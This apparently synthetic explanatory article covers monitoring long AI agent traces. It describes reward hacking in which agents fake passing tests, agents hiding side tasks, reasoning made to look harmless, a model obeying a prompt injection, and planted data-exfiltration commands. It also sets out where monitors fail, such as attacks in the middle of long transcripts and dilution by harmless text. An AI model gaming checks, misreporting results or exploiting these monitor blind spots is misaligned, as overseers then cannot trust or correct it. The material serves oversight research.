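# Monitoring long chains of thought when misbehavior may appear late in the trace

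## What a reasoning monitor does and why long traces are hard for it

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before or between its answers and actions. Developers train reasoning models to produce it because models solve more hard problems when they first work through them in text. The text is mostly ordinary language, so a person or another model can follow it. Many reasoning models now work as agents, which call tools such as a command line or a web browser and use the results to choose the next call. The trace of a run consists of the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

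A monitor reads a trace and outputs either a flag or a suspicion score, a number that rises with the likelihood of misbehavior. Early work mostly prompted a less capable language model to act as the monitor, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and the UK AI Security Institute. When the monitor flags a trace, the developer's system can block the response, swap in a safer action or send the case for closer review.

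### A hack caught in the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (OpenAI, March 2025), gives an early and very clear example of a monitor catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training measures success. The agent, then OpenAI's most advanced model and still in training, had to repair a small code repository. It wrote that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be "Hard", then that it could "fudge" the check by making the verification function always return true. A monitor built from GPT-4o, a weaker model, flagged the run.

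The same team measured how much the reasoning helped the monitor. During training, the agent had discovered two hacks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the test framework skip them. A simple text search finds both in hindsight, which gave the researchers a ground truth. On these coding-agent traces, the same prompted GPT-4o caught 60% of the hacks when it saw only tool calls and final outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. The share caught rose from 40% to 93% for the early exit and from 80% to 97% for the skipped tests. Precision, the share of flags that were right, was similar at 81% and 77%, though flags on any other kind of hack counted as mistakes because the text search covered only these two.

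These hacks were blatant, and nobody knows how many others both the monitor and the researchers missed. The reasoning was also readable partly because no one had trained it to look good. When Baker and colleagues put a monitor's verdict into the reward of a smaller agent, training at first made the agent more capable without making it hack more. With further training, the agent kept hacking but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

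### How much the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, widened the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments, some with tools and some without. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. Some evaluations change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the answer changed. Others use problems with few solution paths and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the code contains a cheat.

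In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. To separate this effect from model size, OpenAI trained a family of models across two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned more could come close to the capability of a larger one that reasoned less, and it was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to run. Exceptions included a test of sycophancy, where a model bends its judgment to please the user. Monitorability on that test was very low.

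In January 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measured how often monitors catch a harder kind of case. Each agent did a software task and a side task that it was supposed to hide, such as installing a package with a known security hole. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 was the agent, the average monitor caught 52% of the successful side tasks without seeing the agent's reasoning and 80% when it could see it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of that model's reasoning rather than the raw text. These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026; the first version showed a much larger gain for GPT-5. The evaluation used six main tasks and nine side tasks, so the exact sizes of the gains deserve little weight, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's results.

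Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would write down that it is about to cheat. First, in a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought. Second, models often think out loud even when they don't need to.

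Neither reason guarantees that the model writes down the incriminating part of its reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on open-weight models doing benign tasks, including a difficult medical diagnosis. They looked at cases where the model reached the right answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so the reasoning could not be a rationalization of an answer it already had. Then they compared how often the model got the diagnosis right with and without a patient attribute in the prompt. If the rates were 50% with the attribute and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers given with the attribute must have depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the reasoning almost never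 mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that the problem fades when the monitored behavior itself takes many consecutive steps of thought. For now, a chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is weak evidence of good behavior, and a monitor should read the actions as well.

### Too long to fit, or too long to read well

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once. As of late 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input may fill 922,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's conversion. Smaller models are the natural choice for a monitor that has to read everything, but their windows can be much smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example,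 takes 200,000 tokens.

Typical agent traces fit easily into the larger context windows. *Interlock*, an October 2026 paper on training agents for long tasks, reports about 84,000 tokens, including reasoning and tool results, and 42 tool calls per trace, averaged over 32,370 runs. One GPT-6 Astra input could hold ten traces of average length. Research agents produce longer traces. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 traces of agents developing scientific ideas, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens and almost 30% exceed 128,000. The longest, at 255,865 tokens, would not fit in Haiku 4.5's context window.

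Overflow is harder to handle when a run outgrows the agent's own context window. When a conversation in Anthropic's apps nears the limit, Claude can summarize the earlier messages and continue, indefinitely if needed. The agent then works from a summary while the full record keeps growing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar setup for generating training conversations, in which the complete trace grows to as many as 512,000 tokens while the model writing it works from a separate, smaller context. Large jobs can also be split up. *QwenGyre* (2026) analyzes a single coding run of 636 requests in which summaries and sub-agents, helper agents that take on parts of the work, divided the record into ten trajectories. A monitor that reads only one trajectory sees a fraction of the job, but to cover the whole job it must read more than any of the agents ever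 had in context.

METR's tasks were much shorter, but the transcripts were still too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 23% of runs and for DeepSeek R1 in 8.7%. METR scored those runs as zero suspicion in its main results. Most of the failures came from agents whose reasoning was visible. That reasoning helps a monitor catch side tasks, but it also pushed transcripts past the weaker monitors' limits.

A monitor may still misread text that fits in its context window. In one METR run, the agent left a machine-learning exercise halfway through to solve a combinatorics puzzle. The monitor, GPT-4o, had the whole transcript but concluded that the agent had kept to its plan and gave it a suspicion score of 0. METR saw lapses like this more often on longer tasks. Monitors can also make the opposite error. In an experiment in *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), monitors gave harmless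 agent traces higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once traces passed 30,000 tokens.

The difficulty of monitoring long traces is probably compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor. More reasoning effort adds text about the decision the monitor is judging, while a long agent run mostly adds text about other things, such as file listings, test output and decisions that were fine.

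### Why the trouble can start late

An agent can behave well for hours and then misbehave without having planned to. The agent in Baker and colleagues' example cheated after judging the honest solution to be hard, which it could only do after looking at the code and the tests. According to them, once a model has written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, it becomes more likely to continue by cheating than by writing an honest fix. A monitor can't find such a sentence before the obstacle appears. In software work, many obstacles appear near the end, because tests can only fail after there is code to test.

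Prompt injections, like obstacles, can trigger misbehavior. These are instructions planted in a page or file, and an agent that browses the web can encounter one at any point in its work. Korbak and colleagues cite a model that followed one and wrote in its reasoning, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

At *Interlock*'s averages, each tool call comes with about 2,000 tokens of trace. If one call in 150 runs into something that tempts the agent to cheat, the first temptation in a long run comes, on average, at the 150th call, after about 300,000 tokens of honest work.

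### Measuring a monitor on a small trace

In a hypothetical trace of 8,000 tokens, an agent has to speed up a program that imports data. The monitor scores each 1,000-token window after the agent finishes writing it, and any score of 0.6 or more raises an alarm.

| Window | What the agent does | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the task and the code | 0.05 |
| 2 | Plans the changes | 0.05 |
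| 3 | Deletes a temporary folder of its own | 0.65 |
| 4 | Rewrites the import function | 0.10 |
| 5 | Runs the tests; two fail | 0.20 |
| 6 | Reasons that a real fix is slow and that it could just return the expected values | 0.45 |
| 7 | Edits the function to return those values | 0.80 |
| 8 | Reports that all tests pass | 0.30 |

The onset is where the trace first becomes unsafe, here the start of window 6, after 5,000 tokens. The unsafe span runs from there to the end. The monitor raises its first alarm after the onset once it has read window 7, at 7,000 tokens, so the detection delay is 2,000 tokens, and the agent has already made its edit by then.

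The alarm in window 3 is false. The monitor flagged one of the five safe windows, so its false-alarm rate is 20% per safe window. Even a monitor with a low rate per window can raise false alarms on too many traces to be useful. Suppose a better monitor flags only 1% of safe windows, and its errors are independent. On a harmless trace of 84 windows, about the length of an average *Interlock* run, it would still have a 57% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

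The miss rate is the share of unsafe traces that the monitor never flags, so measuring it takes more than one trace. If the monitor fails to flag 10 of 50 unsafe traces, its miss rate is 20% and its recall is 80%. Counting whole traces can make a monitor look better than it is, though. If window 7 had scored 0.10, the trace would still have counted as caught because of the false alarm in window 3.

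### The designer's choices

Anyone building a monitor for long traces has to decide what it reads. Reading the entire prefix, meaning everything up to the current point, after every tool call gives the monitor the most information but takes the most compute. An average *Interlock* run would require reading about 1.8 million tokens, over twenty times the length of the trace, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. Three alternatives take less compute. The monitor can read only a recent window of the trace. A probe, which is a small classifier, can read the model's internal activations instead of its text. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and passes the doubtful cases to one that needs more.

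A monitor that reads a trace in pieces needs some memory of earlier pieces. Window 7 on its own contains a function that returns fixed values, which programmers often write as a placeholder. The function looks suspicious only to a reader who knows that two tests had just failed and that the agent had called the real fix slow.

The monitor has to combine the scores into one verdict. In the made-up trace, the highest score is 0.80 and the average is 0.33. If 92 windows scoring 0.05 are added to the front, the average drops to 0.07 while the maximum stays the same. But with the maximum, any of the extra windows can set off a false alarm.

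Finally, the monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the right level depends on what the alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. Stopping a day-long job requires stronger evidence. On the small trace, a threshold of 0.4 raises the alarm after window 6, when the agent has written down the idea but has not yet edited the function. A threshold of 0.7 avoids the false alarm over the temporary folder, but the warning comes after the edit.

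## How language-model monitors get worse as the transcript grows

Language-model monitors overlook more bad commands as the harmless text around them grows. This affects the simplest monitor for a long trace, a single model that reads everything once and gives one verdict. Such a monitor needs no memory of earlier pieces and no rule for combining scores, and large context windows have made it practical even for very long traces. In March 2026, Anthropic made a one-million-token window generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 and charged no premium for long prompts, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

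### 800,000 harmless tokens before the attack

Martin and Roger ran the most direct test in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), where they had frontier models judge transcripts of coding agents. They write that real transcripts of this kind often exceed 500,000 tokens, while those in earlier tests of agent monitors rarely exceeded 100,000.

Martin and Roger built their long transcripts in two ways. For one test, they took a clean session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's command-line calls. The command either sent some of the user's data to an address on Amazon's cloud or downloaded and ran a script, and anyone who read that line would see the problem. The other test used subtler attacks, from MonitorBench transcripts in which the agent maliciously disables a firewall. Martin and Roger added clean Claude Code sessions before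 these transcripts and, in some runs, after them too.

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. It listed kinds of harm to look for, such as sabotage and deception, and told the monitor to answer true or false on the first line. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

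With 800,000 tokens of harmless work in front of the MonitorBench attack, all three models missed it 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcript. Once the transcript was long, every monitor sometimes missed even the obvious planted commands.

These multiples are easy to misread because they depend on the miss rate in the short version. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed at most about 3% of the attacks in the short version. It could have gone from 1% to 30%, or from 3% to 90%. A monitor whose misses only doubled, from 40% to 80%, could still be worse on long transcripts. Comparisons between the three models are also unreliable, because Martin and Roger checked that each false-alarm rate was below 2% of clean transcripts but did not measure it precisely. One model may have been more likely to answer "true" than another. It is safer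 to compare a model with itself at two lengths, using the same prompt.

When a monitor misses an attack in a long transcript, it may have lost the ability to distinguish the attack from ordinary work, or it may still rate the attack as more suspicious, but not suspicious enough to answer "true". Lowering the threshold would restore recall only in the second case. Suspicion scores could separate the two cases, but Martin and Roger collected only true-or-false answers. Yang and colleagues did collect scores, and in their experiment long harmless traces looked more suspicious, so length doesn't shift all monitors' judgments in the same direction.

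The attacks were also short and self-contained. A reader can recognize a command that uploads the user's data without remembering anything from the previous 800,000 tokens, so the planted-command test measures whether a monitor notices an attack but barely tests its memory. Detecting the function that returned fixed values in the earlier small trace would test memory as well. Martin and Roger suspect that attacks spread over many steps would be even harder to catch, but they didn't test any.

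Splicing also makes it uncertain whether real sessions would be easier or harder to monitor than these. A sudden change of project just before the firewall attack might make the attack easier to detect, in which case real sessions would be harder. Or the unrelated work might make detection more difficult than a single coherent job would, in which case real sessions would be easier. Determining which effect is larger would require long transcripts in which an agent actually goes wrong late.

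### Worst in the middle

Harmless text after the attack also lowers detection. Martin and Roger padded the MonitorBench transcripts on both sides. With extended thinking turned off, detection fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens came before the attack and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking turned on also caught fewer attacks, but its decline was much smaller. When Martin and Roger moved the planted command to different places within a long transcript, the monitors had the most trouble finding it in the middle, and this effect was stronger without extended thinking.

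The required reply format may explain part of this. A model with thinking turned off must write its verdict before writing anything else about the transcript. With thinking on, it can first go back over the tool calls and list the ones that look odd. More reasoning effort usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when given one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench attack.

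When a monitor reads a finished trace, the unsafe span may be anywhere in it. If an agent cheats on a test two-thirds of the way through a long job and spends the rest writing documentation, the cheating is in the part of the transcript where these monitors did worst.

### Dilution and sheer length

Padding a transcript makes it longer and also makes the unsafe part a smaller share of the text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated these two effects for guardrails, which are models trained to classify a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe. It tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately, on texts of 256 to 32,768 words.

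These texts are far shorter than Martin and Roger's, and none are agent traces, but they are closer in length to a long stretch of pure reasoning. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5, an open model, writes up to 96,000 tokens of reasoning on a single competition mathematics problem.

Chen and colleagues took labeled examples from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia sentences that a panel of guardrails had classified as harmless. As a control, they filled the same length with copies of the unsafe example. Recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest with harmless filler, and from 85% to 68% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, although the control probably understates the effect of length, since repeating the unsafe text gives a guardrail many chances to detect it.

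Attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, may explain the decline. Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guardrails as each produced its verdict. From the shortest texts to the longest, the share of attention on the unsafe example fell by a factor of three to five. That drop was much smaller than the 128-fold growth in the text, so the guardrails were still picking out the unsafe part fairly well, but the filler took a growing share of their attention. As the share on the unsafe example fell, so did the margin in favor of answering "unsafe" over "safe".

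When the guardrails received only the unsafe example, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they received an equal amount of random filler instead, recall fell to 24%. Shortening the text therefore helps only if the unsafe example is kept.

Some guardrails held up far better than others. This table gives the share of unsafe examples that five of them caught amid harmless filler, from Chen and colleagues:

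| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on the shortest texts but catches almost nothing on the longest, partly because about 40% of its outputs at that length no longer contained a readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted each of those as an error. A developer who chooses a monitor by its score on short text may therefore pick one that does badly on long text, and can avoid this only by testing each candidate on text as long as it will have to read.

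False alarms fell only slightly in Chen and colleagues' tests. As the text grew, the share of safe examples that the guardrails passed rose by 1.3 points on average, with increases for 11 of the 15. Llama Guard 3 passed 92% of the safe examples at the shortest length and 98% at the longest. So most of these guardrails were at least partly reluctant in the sense above, becoming more likely to label longer text safe whatever it contained. Recall also fell when the filler wasn't encyclopedia text. The six guardrails lost an average of 35 points with source code as filler and 41 with real chat conversations.

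### Finding a planted fact and judging conduct

Developers had some reason to expect monitors to handle long transcripts better than they do. For years, the usual test of a long context window was the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. By mid-2025, leading models scored close to perfectly on this test.

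Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications, showed in its report *Context Rot* (2025) that those scores cover little. The name came from the forum Hacker News, where a user had weeks earlier blamed falling output quality on a context full of "distractions and dead ends". Willison (2025) quoted the comment that June.

The standard test hides a sentence in a long text and uses a question that shares most of its words, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. Chroma asked 18 models, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and varied how closely the hidden answer resembled the question. The models did well on the less similar pairs in short texts, but as the text grew, their performance fell faster on those pairs than on the more similar ones.

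Models also do worse when the input contains sentences that are on topic but answer a different question. When Chroma added one such sentence, about the best writing tip from a college professor, performance fell. It fell further with four, and the effect grew as the input got longer.

Chroma tested retrieval at 11 positions in a document and found that position made no notable difference, whereas some monitors did worst in the middle of the transcript. The difference in task may not fully explain this, because the models and lengths also differed. Still, a monitor that passes a retrieval test at every position can be worse at judging conduct in the middle of a transcript.

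Monitoring differs from a needle test in several ways that Chroma's results suggest should matter. The monitor's prompt mentions "sabotage" or "security weakening", while the transcript contains a shell command that shares no words with the prompt. A coding session also contains many harmless actions that resemble misbehavior. When an agent installs software, it routinely downloads and runs scripts, and a malicious download looks much like the rest. Finally, a needle test always contains something to find, whereas most transcripts contain no misbehavior, and Martin and Roger had tuned their prompts so that the monitors would almost always answer "false" on those.

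Even a model that has found the right passage may fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the information and the question in ordinary math, coding and general-knowledge problems. They separately had the models recite the information and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

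Blank space also hurt performance. In one example, a model had to compute a variable from two given facts, with 25,000 spaces before the question. It correctly worked out that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and gave up.

The models in that study are now old, and the larger ones differed widely. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost as much as 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about current monitors. Still, a needle test measures only whether a model can find the evidence, which is a separate ability from drawing the right conclusion from it.

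Monitors can fail even on short transcripts. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine models monitor short sessions in which a user asked an assistant for a personal detail and the assistant sometimes gave out another customer's. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean sessions they approved. Guessing gives 50%.

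When Xu told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. (The lower starting figure comes from a separate run.) The models already had the evidence but were not making the right comparison. A monitor of a long agent trace has to choose the right comparison for hundreds of different tool calls, with one general instruction.

A code-auditing experiment suggests that long contexts also make models worse at applying comparisons they have already been given. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, performed an audit that the researchers graded with 24 fixed checks. It passed 8 of 10 runs when the context held about 11,000 characters and 3 of 10 when it held about 299,000 characters of relevant material. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and the agent was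 auditing code rather than watching another agent, though an audit is closer to a monitor's work than a search for a hidden sentence is.

### Repeated checks, reminders and fine-tuning

Martin and Roger tried three ways to recover the lost recall. The first was to run the monitor repeatedly as the trace grew, each time on everything up to the latest action. To save computation, they also tried running it after only some of the actions, as Anthropic describes doing in a sabotage risk report. More frequent checks caught more attacks because the monitor could see each one while it was still recent.

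With repeated checks, an attack in the middle of the transcript is checked while it is still at the end, where the monitors did better, but the text before it remains. In Martin and Roger's main experiment, all the padding came before the attack, and that alone multiplied the misses. Frequent checks therefore probably can't bring the miss rate down to that of a short transcript when the attack is subtle.

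Repeated checks also require a lot of reading, because the monitor rereads the transcript from the start each time. If each tool call adds 2,000 tokens, checking after every call in an 800,000-token trace means 400 checks and about 160 million tokens of reading. Checking once every 100,000 tokens reduces the total to 3.6 million, but an attack may then be followed by almost 100,000 tokens of later work before the monitor first sees it. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

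Reminders need much less computation. Martin and Roger had noticed that monitors could spot a planted command if the transcript stopped right after it. So they kept the full transcript and inserted a short reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the planted commands, but not with the MonitorBench attacks when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A plausible explanation is that a reminder makes the monitor look again at the call it has just read, which is enough when the call is plainly malicious but not when the monitor has to work out why disabling a firewall was wrong in that situation.

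Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, gave the weakest results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks with up to 65,000 tokens of context, less than a tenth of the length at which they had seen the large losses. One training set, made of real transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks, greatly improved performance on the planted commands, which look very similar to those attacks. It made no statistically significant difference on MonitorBench attacks with padding in front.

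The other training set used artificial records instead of transcripts, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases, in the hope that the model would learn to check long text against rules. The model improved slightly on planted commands but got worse on the padded MonitorBench attacks. Making the logs more varied didn't help. Martin and Roger think the first set helped mostly by making the model more alert to out-of-place commands, and they consider neither set good enough for training a real monitor.

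Chen and colleagues had more success by adjusting the guardrails directly, without any training. Each layer of a Transformer has many attention heads, which each weight the earlier text differently. In the six guardrails they examined, a small set of heads gave more weight to the unsafe example at every length. Chen and colleagues made those heads put even more weight on the text they already weighted most, using settings that depended on the length of the text. Average scores across five benchmarks rose by about 13 points, with almost no extra computation.

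The guardrail that benefited most gained 28 points, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained only about one. Nobody has shown that the method works at 800,000 tokens. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a monitor from OpenAI or Anthropic can't use it. Splitting the text into chunks raised scores more but took more computation.

Newer models may do better on their own. Martin and Roger think that better post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained language model particular skills and habits, could reduce the problem further. Long contexts were still causing trouble in mid-2026. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four leading open models, working as search agents rather than monitors, were more likely to give up or offer uncertain answers too early as their context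 grew. No published repeat of Martin and Roger's test appears to cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or other models released since, so it is unknown how often today's best monitors would miss the same attacks.

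## Truncation and sliding windows

The simplest way to keep a monitor from losing track of a long trace is to show it less text at once. A developer can truncate the trace to a fixed number of tokens, or divide it into windows that the monitor scores one at a time. But truncation leaves part of the trace unread, and windows separate passages that may only make sense together.

### Keeping the start, the end or both

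Suppose a finished trace has 1,000,000 tokens and the monitor can read only 50,000 of them. If the developer keeps the start, the monitor reads the task, the user's permissions and the agent's first plans, but it can't catch misbehavior that starts after token 50,000. Running the monitor again later in the task doesn't help, because it would read the same 50,000 tokens.

Keeping only the end of the trace works better when misbehavior comes late, such as when an agent falsifies its final report. It fails if the agent cheats at token 700,000 and works honestly from then on. The monitor also loses the user's instructions, so if an agent deletes a database, the last 50,000 tokens may not show whether the user asked for that.

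In a million-token trace, keeping the first 10,000 tokens as well as the last 40,000 restores the instructions, but the monitor still doesn't read the 950,000 tokens in between.

These blind spots shrink if the monitor runs while the agent is working. Reading the latest 50,000 tokens after every 25,000 new ones creates a sliding window that eventually covers the whole trace. A developer can also put the user's instructions at the top of every window. Repeating 2,000 tokens of instructions in 38 later windows adds only 76,000 tokens of reading.

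Software can also truncate a trace one tool result at a time. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) replayed 864 recorded tool results from 31 agent runs through a rule that kept only the start of each result. The rule damaged every result over the budget, while a rule that took account of rows damaged none. Only 2.5% of calls went over the budget, so the fault was easy to overlook, but those calls included half of the process listings. In a recording of a real deployment with 21 containers, the cut removed the entire class of evidence about the container at fault. The reader in that study was the agent itself, but a monitor that receives the same shortened results lacks the same evidence.

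### How wide a window has to be

Sliding windows have two settings, the width w (the number of tokens in each window) and the stride s (the number of tokens between the starts of consecutive windows). Together they determine the longest unsafe span that is guaranteed to fit entirely inside one window.

Let the windows start at tokens 1, 1 + s, 1 + 2s and so on, with the last one reaching the end of the trace. An unsafe span of length ℓ that starts at token a ends at token a + ℓ − 1. A window that starts at token p ends at token p + w − 1. It contains the whole span if it starts no later than the span and ends no earlier, which means

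a + ℓ − w ≤ p ≤ a.

That range contains w − ℓ + 1 possible starting tokens. Since a new window starts every s tokens, any s consecutive tokens include a start. The range is therefore sure to include one if w − ℓ + 1 ≥ s, or

w ≥ ℓ + s − 1.

The worst case is a span that begins on the last token before a new window starts. The new window misses the span's first token, and the previous window covers at most the first w − s + 1 tokens of the span.

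With a window length of w = 50,000 tokens and a stride of s = 25,000, a trace of 1,000,000 tokens needs 39 windows, and the monitor reads 1.95 million tokens in total. Any span of up to 25,001 tokens is sure to fall inside a window. A span of 40,000 tokens fits inside a single window for about 40% of its possible starting points, and a span of more than 50,000 tokens never fits.

A smaller stride guarantees longer spans but requires more reading:

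| Stride, with 50,000-token windows | Windows | Tokens read | Longest guaranteed span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (no overlap) | 20 | 1.00 million | 1 |
| 25,000 | 39 | 1.95 million | 25,001 |
| 12,500 | 77 | 3.85 million | 37,501 |
| 5,000 | 191 | 9.55 million | 45,001 |

Without overlap, even a two-token span can fall across a boundary. Widening the windows is another way to increase coverage. With w = 100,000 and s = 75,000, any span of up to 25,001 tokens is again guaranteed to fit in one window, but the monitor needs only 13 windows and reads 1.3 million tokens. However, each window then holds twice as much harmless text in which the monitor can overlook the attack.

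The stride also limits the monitor's delay. Once the first window has filled, the monitor reads any guaranteed span in full at most s − 1 tokens after the span ends, which is 24,999 tokens in the main example.

Rereading the entire prefix every 25,000 tokens, like the repeated checks that Martin and Roger tried, takes 40 checks and 20.5 million tokens, more than ten times as many as the 39 windows. Caching can avoid much of the extra processing, because the beginning of a prefix doesn't change between checks and a system can reuse its stored computation on that text. Each new window starts at a different token, so the system generally has to process the overlap again. Windows reliably keep the input short, but whether they also save money depends on the system.

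### A test of all four methods

Coverage ensures that the monitor reads the span, but the monitor may still misjudge it. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) compared the ways of cutting text, using the same documents for each. Its model, Laya, is far smaller than a language-model monitor. Laya answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether a message is urgent, and by default reads at most 512 tokens, including the question. The documents were synthetic and did not involve misbehavior. Each contained a short passage that determined the answer, placed somewhere in 1,000 or 1,800 tokens of filler.

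For the overlapping windows, Khan and T took the answer from whichever window made the model most confident. The table gives the share of correct answers on 1,120 documents, for the released model and for a version fine-tuned on short texts:

| What the model read | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 28% | 33% |
| The end | 32% | 33% |
| Half from the start, half from the end | 34% | 39% |
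| Overlapping windows | 40% | 46% |
| Nearly everything at once, with a 2,048-token limit | 33% | 39% |

The windows were 312 tokens wide with a stride of 156, so any span of up to 157 tokens fell whole inside at least one window. This covered all the deciding passages, which were about 20 to 60 tokens long. The released model still got only 40% of the answers right, where guessing would get about 27% on questions like these. Reading the whole document in a single pass also included the deciding passage, but did worse than the windows. Khan and T conclude that windows helped because each contained less distracting text, which fits what happened to monitors in long transcripts. The windows took about twice as long as a single pass with the larger limit (226 milliseconds against 117 for an 1,800-token document).

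Khan and T fine-tuned a third version of Laya on longer documents, and it handled long text much better, but nobody tested it with windows. It is therefore unknown whether windows would still help a model that has learned to handle long text, which is the comparison that matters most for today's frontier monitors.

The same model's results show that a span split by a boundary isn't necessarily lost. The model answered 28% of questions correctly when none of the deciding passage was inside its limit, 48% when 40% of the passage was, and 76% when all of it was. The coverage rule is therefore cautious for evidence that can be recognized from a part, such as an angry complaint, but a two-step theft may look like ordinary work when only half of it is visible.

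When a cut removed the deciding passage, the released model's average confidence was 0.57, the same as when the passage was visible. The model had no sign that anything was missing from the document. A misbehavior monitor could fail in the same way, confidently passing a trace because it was given only the harmless part. Software can record that it cut text, as Laya's does, but the record doesn't show whether the missing text mattered, so a sensible response is to have the monitor read the rest.

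### Where the evidence sits

Studies of shorter texts suggest that where evidence appears depends on the kind of behavior, so a monitor that keeps only one part of a trace may miss the evidence.

Evidence of misbehavior can appear early when the temptation is in the prompt. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open-weight reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would comply or refuse. Their best predictor was a probe on the model's activations. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose roughly linearly from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judged that reliable prediction required about half of the reasoning.

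Guessing at the base rate scored 27 on the same benchmark, so the probe had useful information before the model started reasoning, probably from the request itself. This makes the task easy for a monitor that keeps the start of the trace. But when an agent decides to cheat after its tests fail, its trace doesn't start with such a request.

The harmful part of a model's answer usually starts after an innocent opening. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Kelp* because their detector learns to expect a harmless opening. They used a language model to find the first harmful word in answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and only 1.25% of the answers had it among the first ten words. In one answer, the detector gave the opening ethical disclaimer risk scores between 0.24 and 0.48. The scores passed 0.9 when the answer reached concrete technical steps for finding vulnerabilities and getting at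 customer data. A monitor that kept only the opening would have missed those steps. All these answers fit in a single window, however, so they can't show how often harm starts after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

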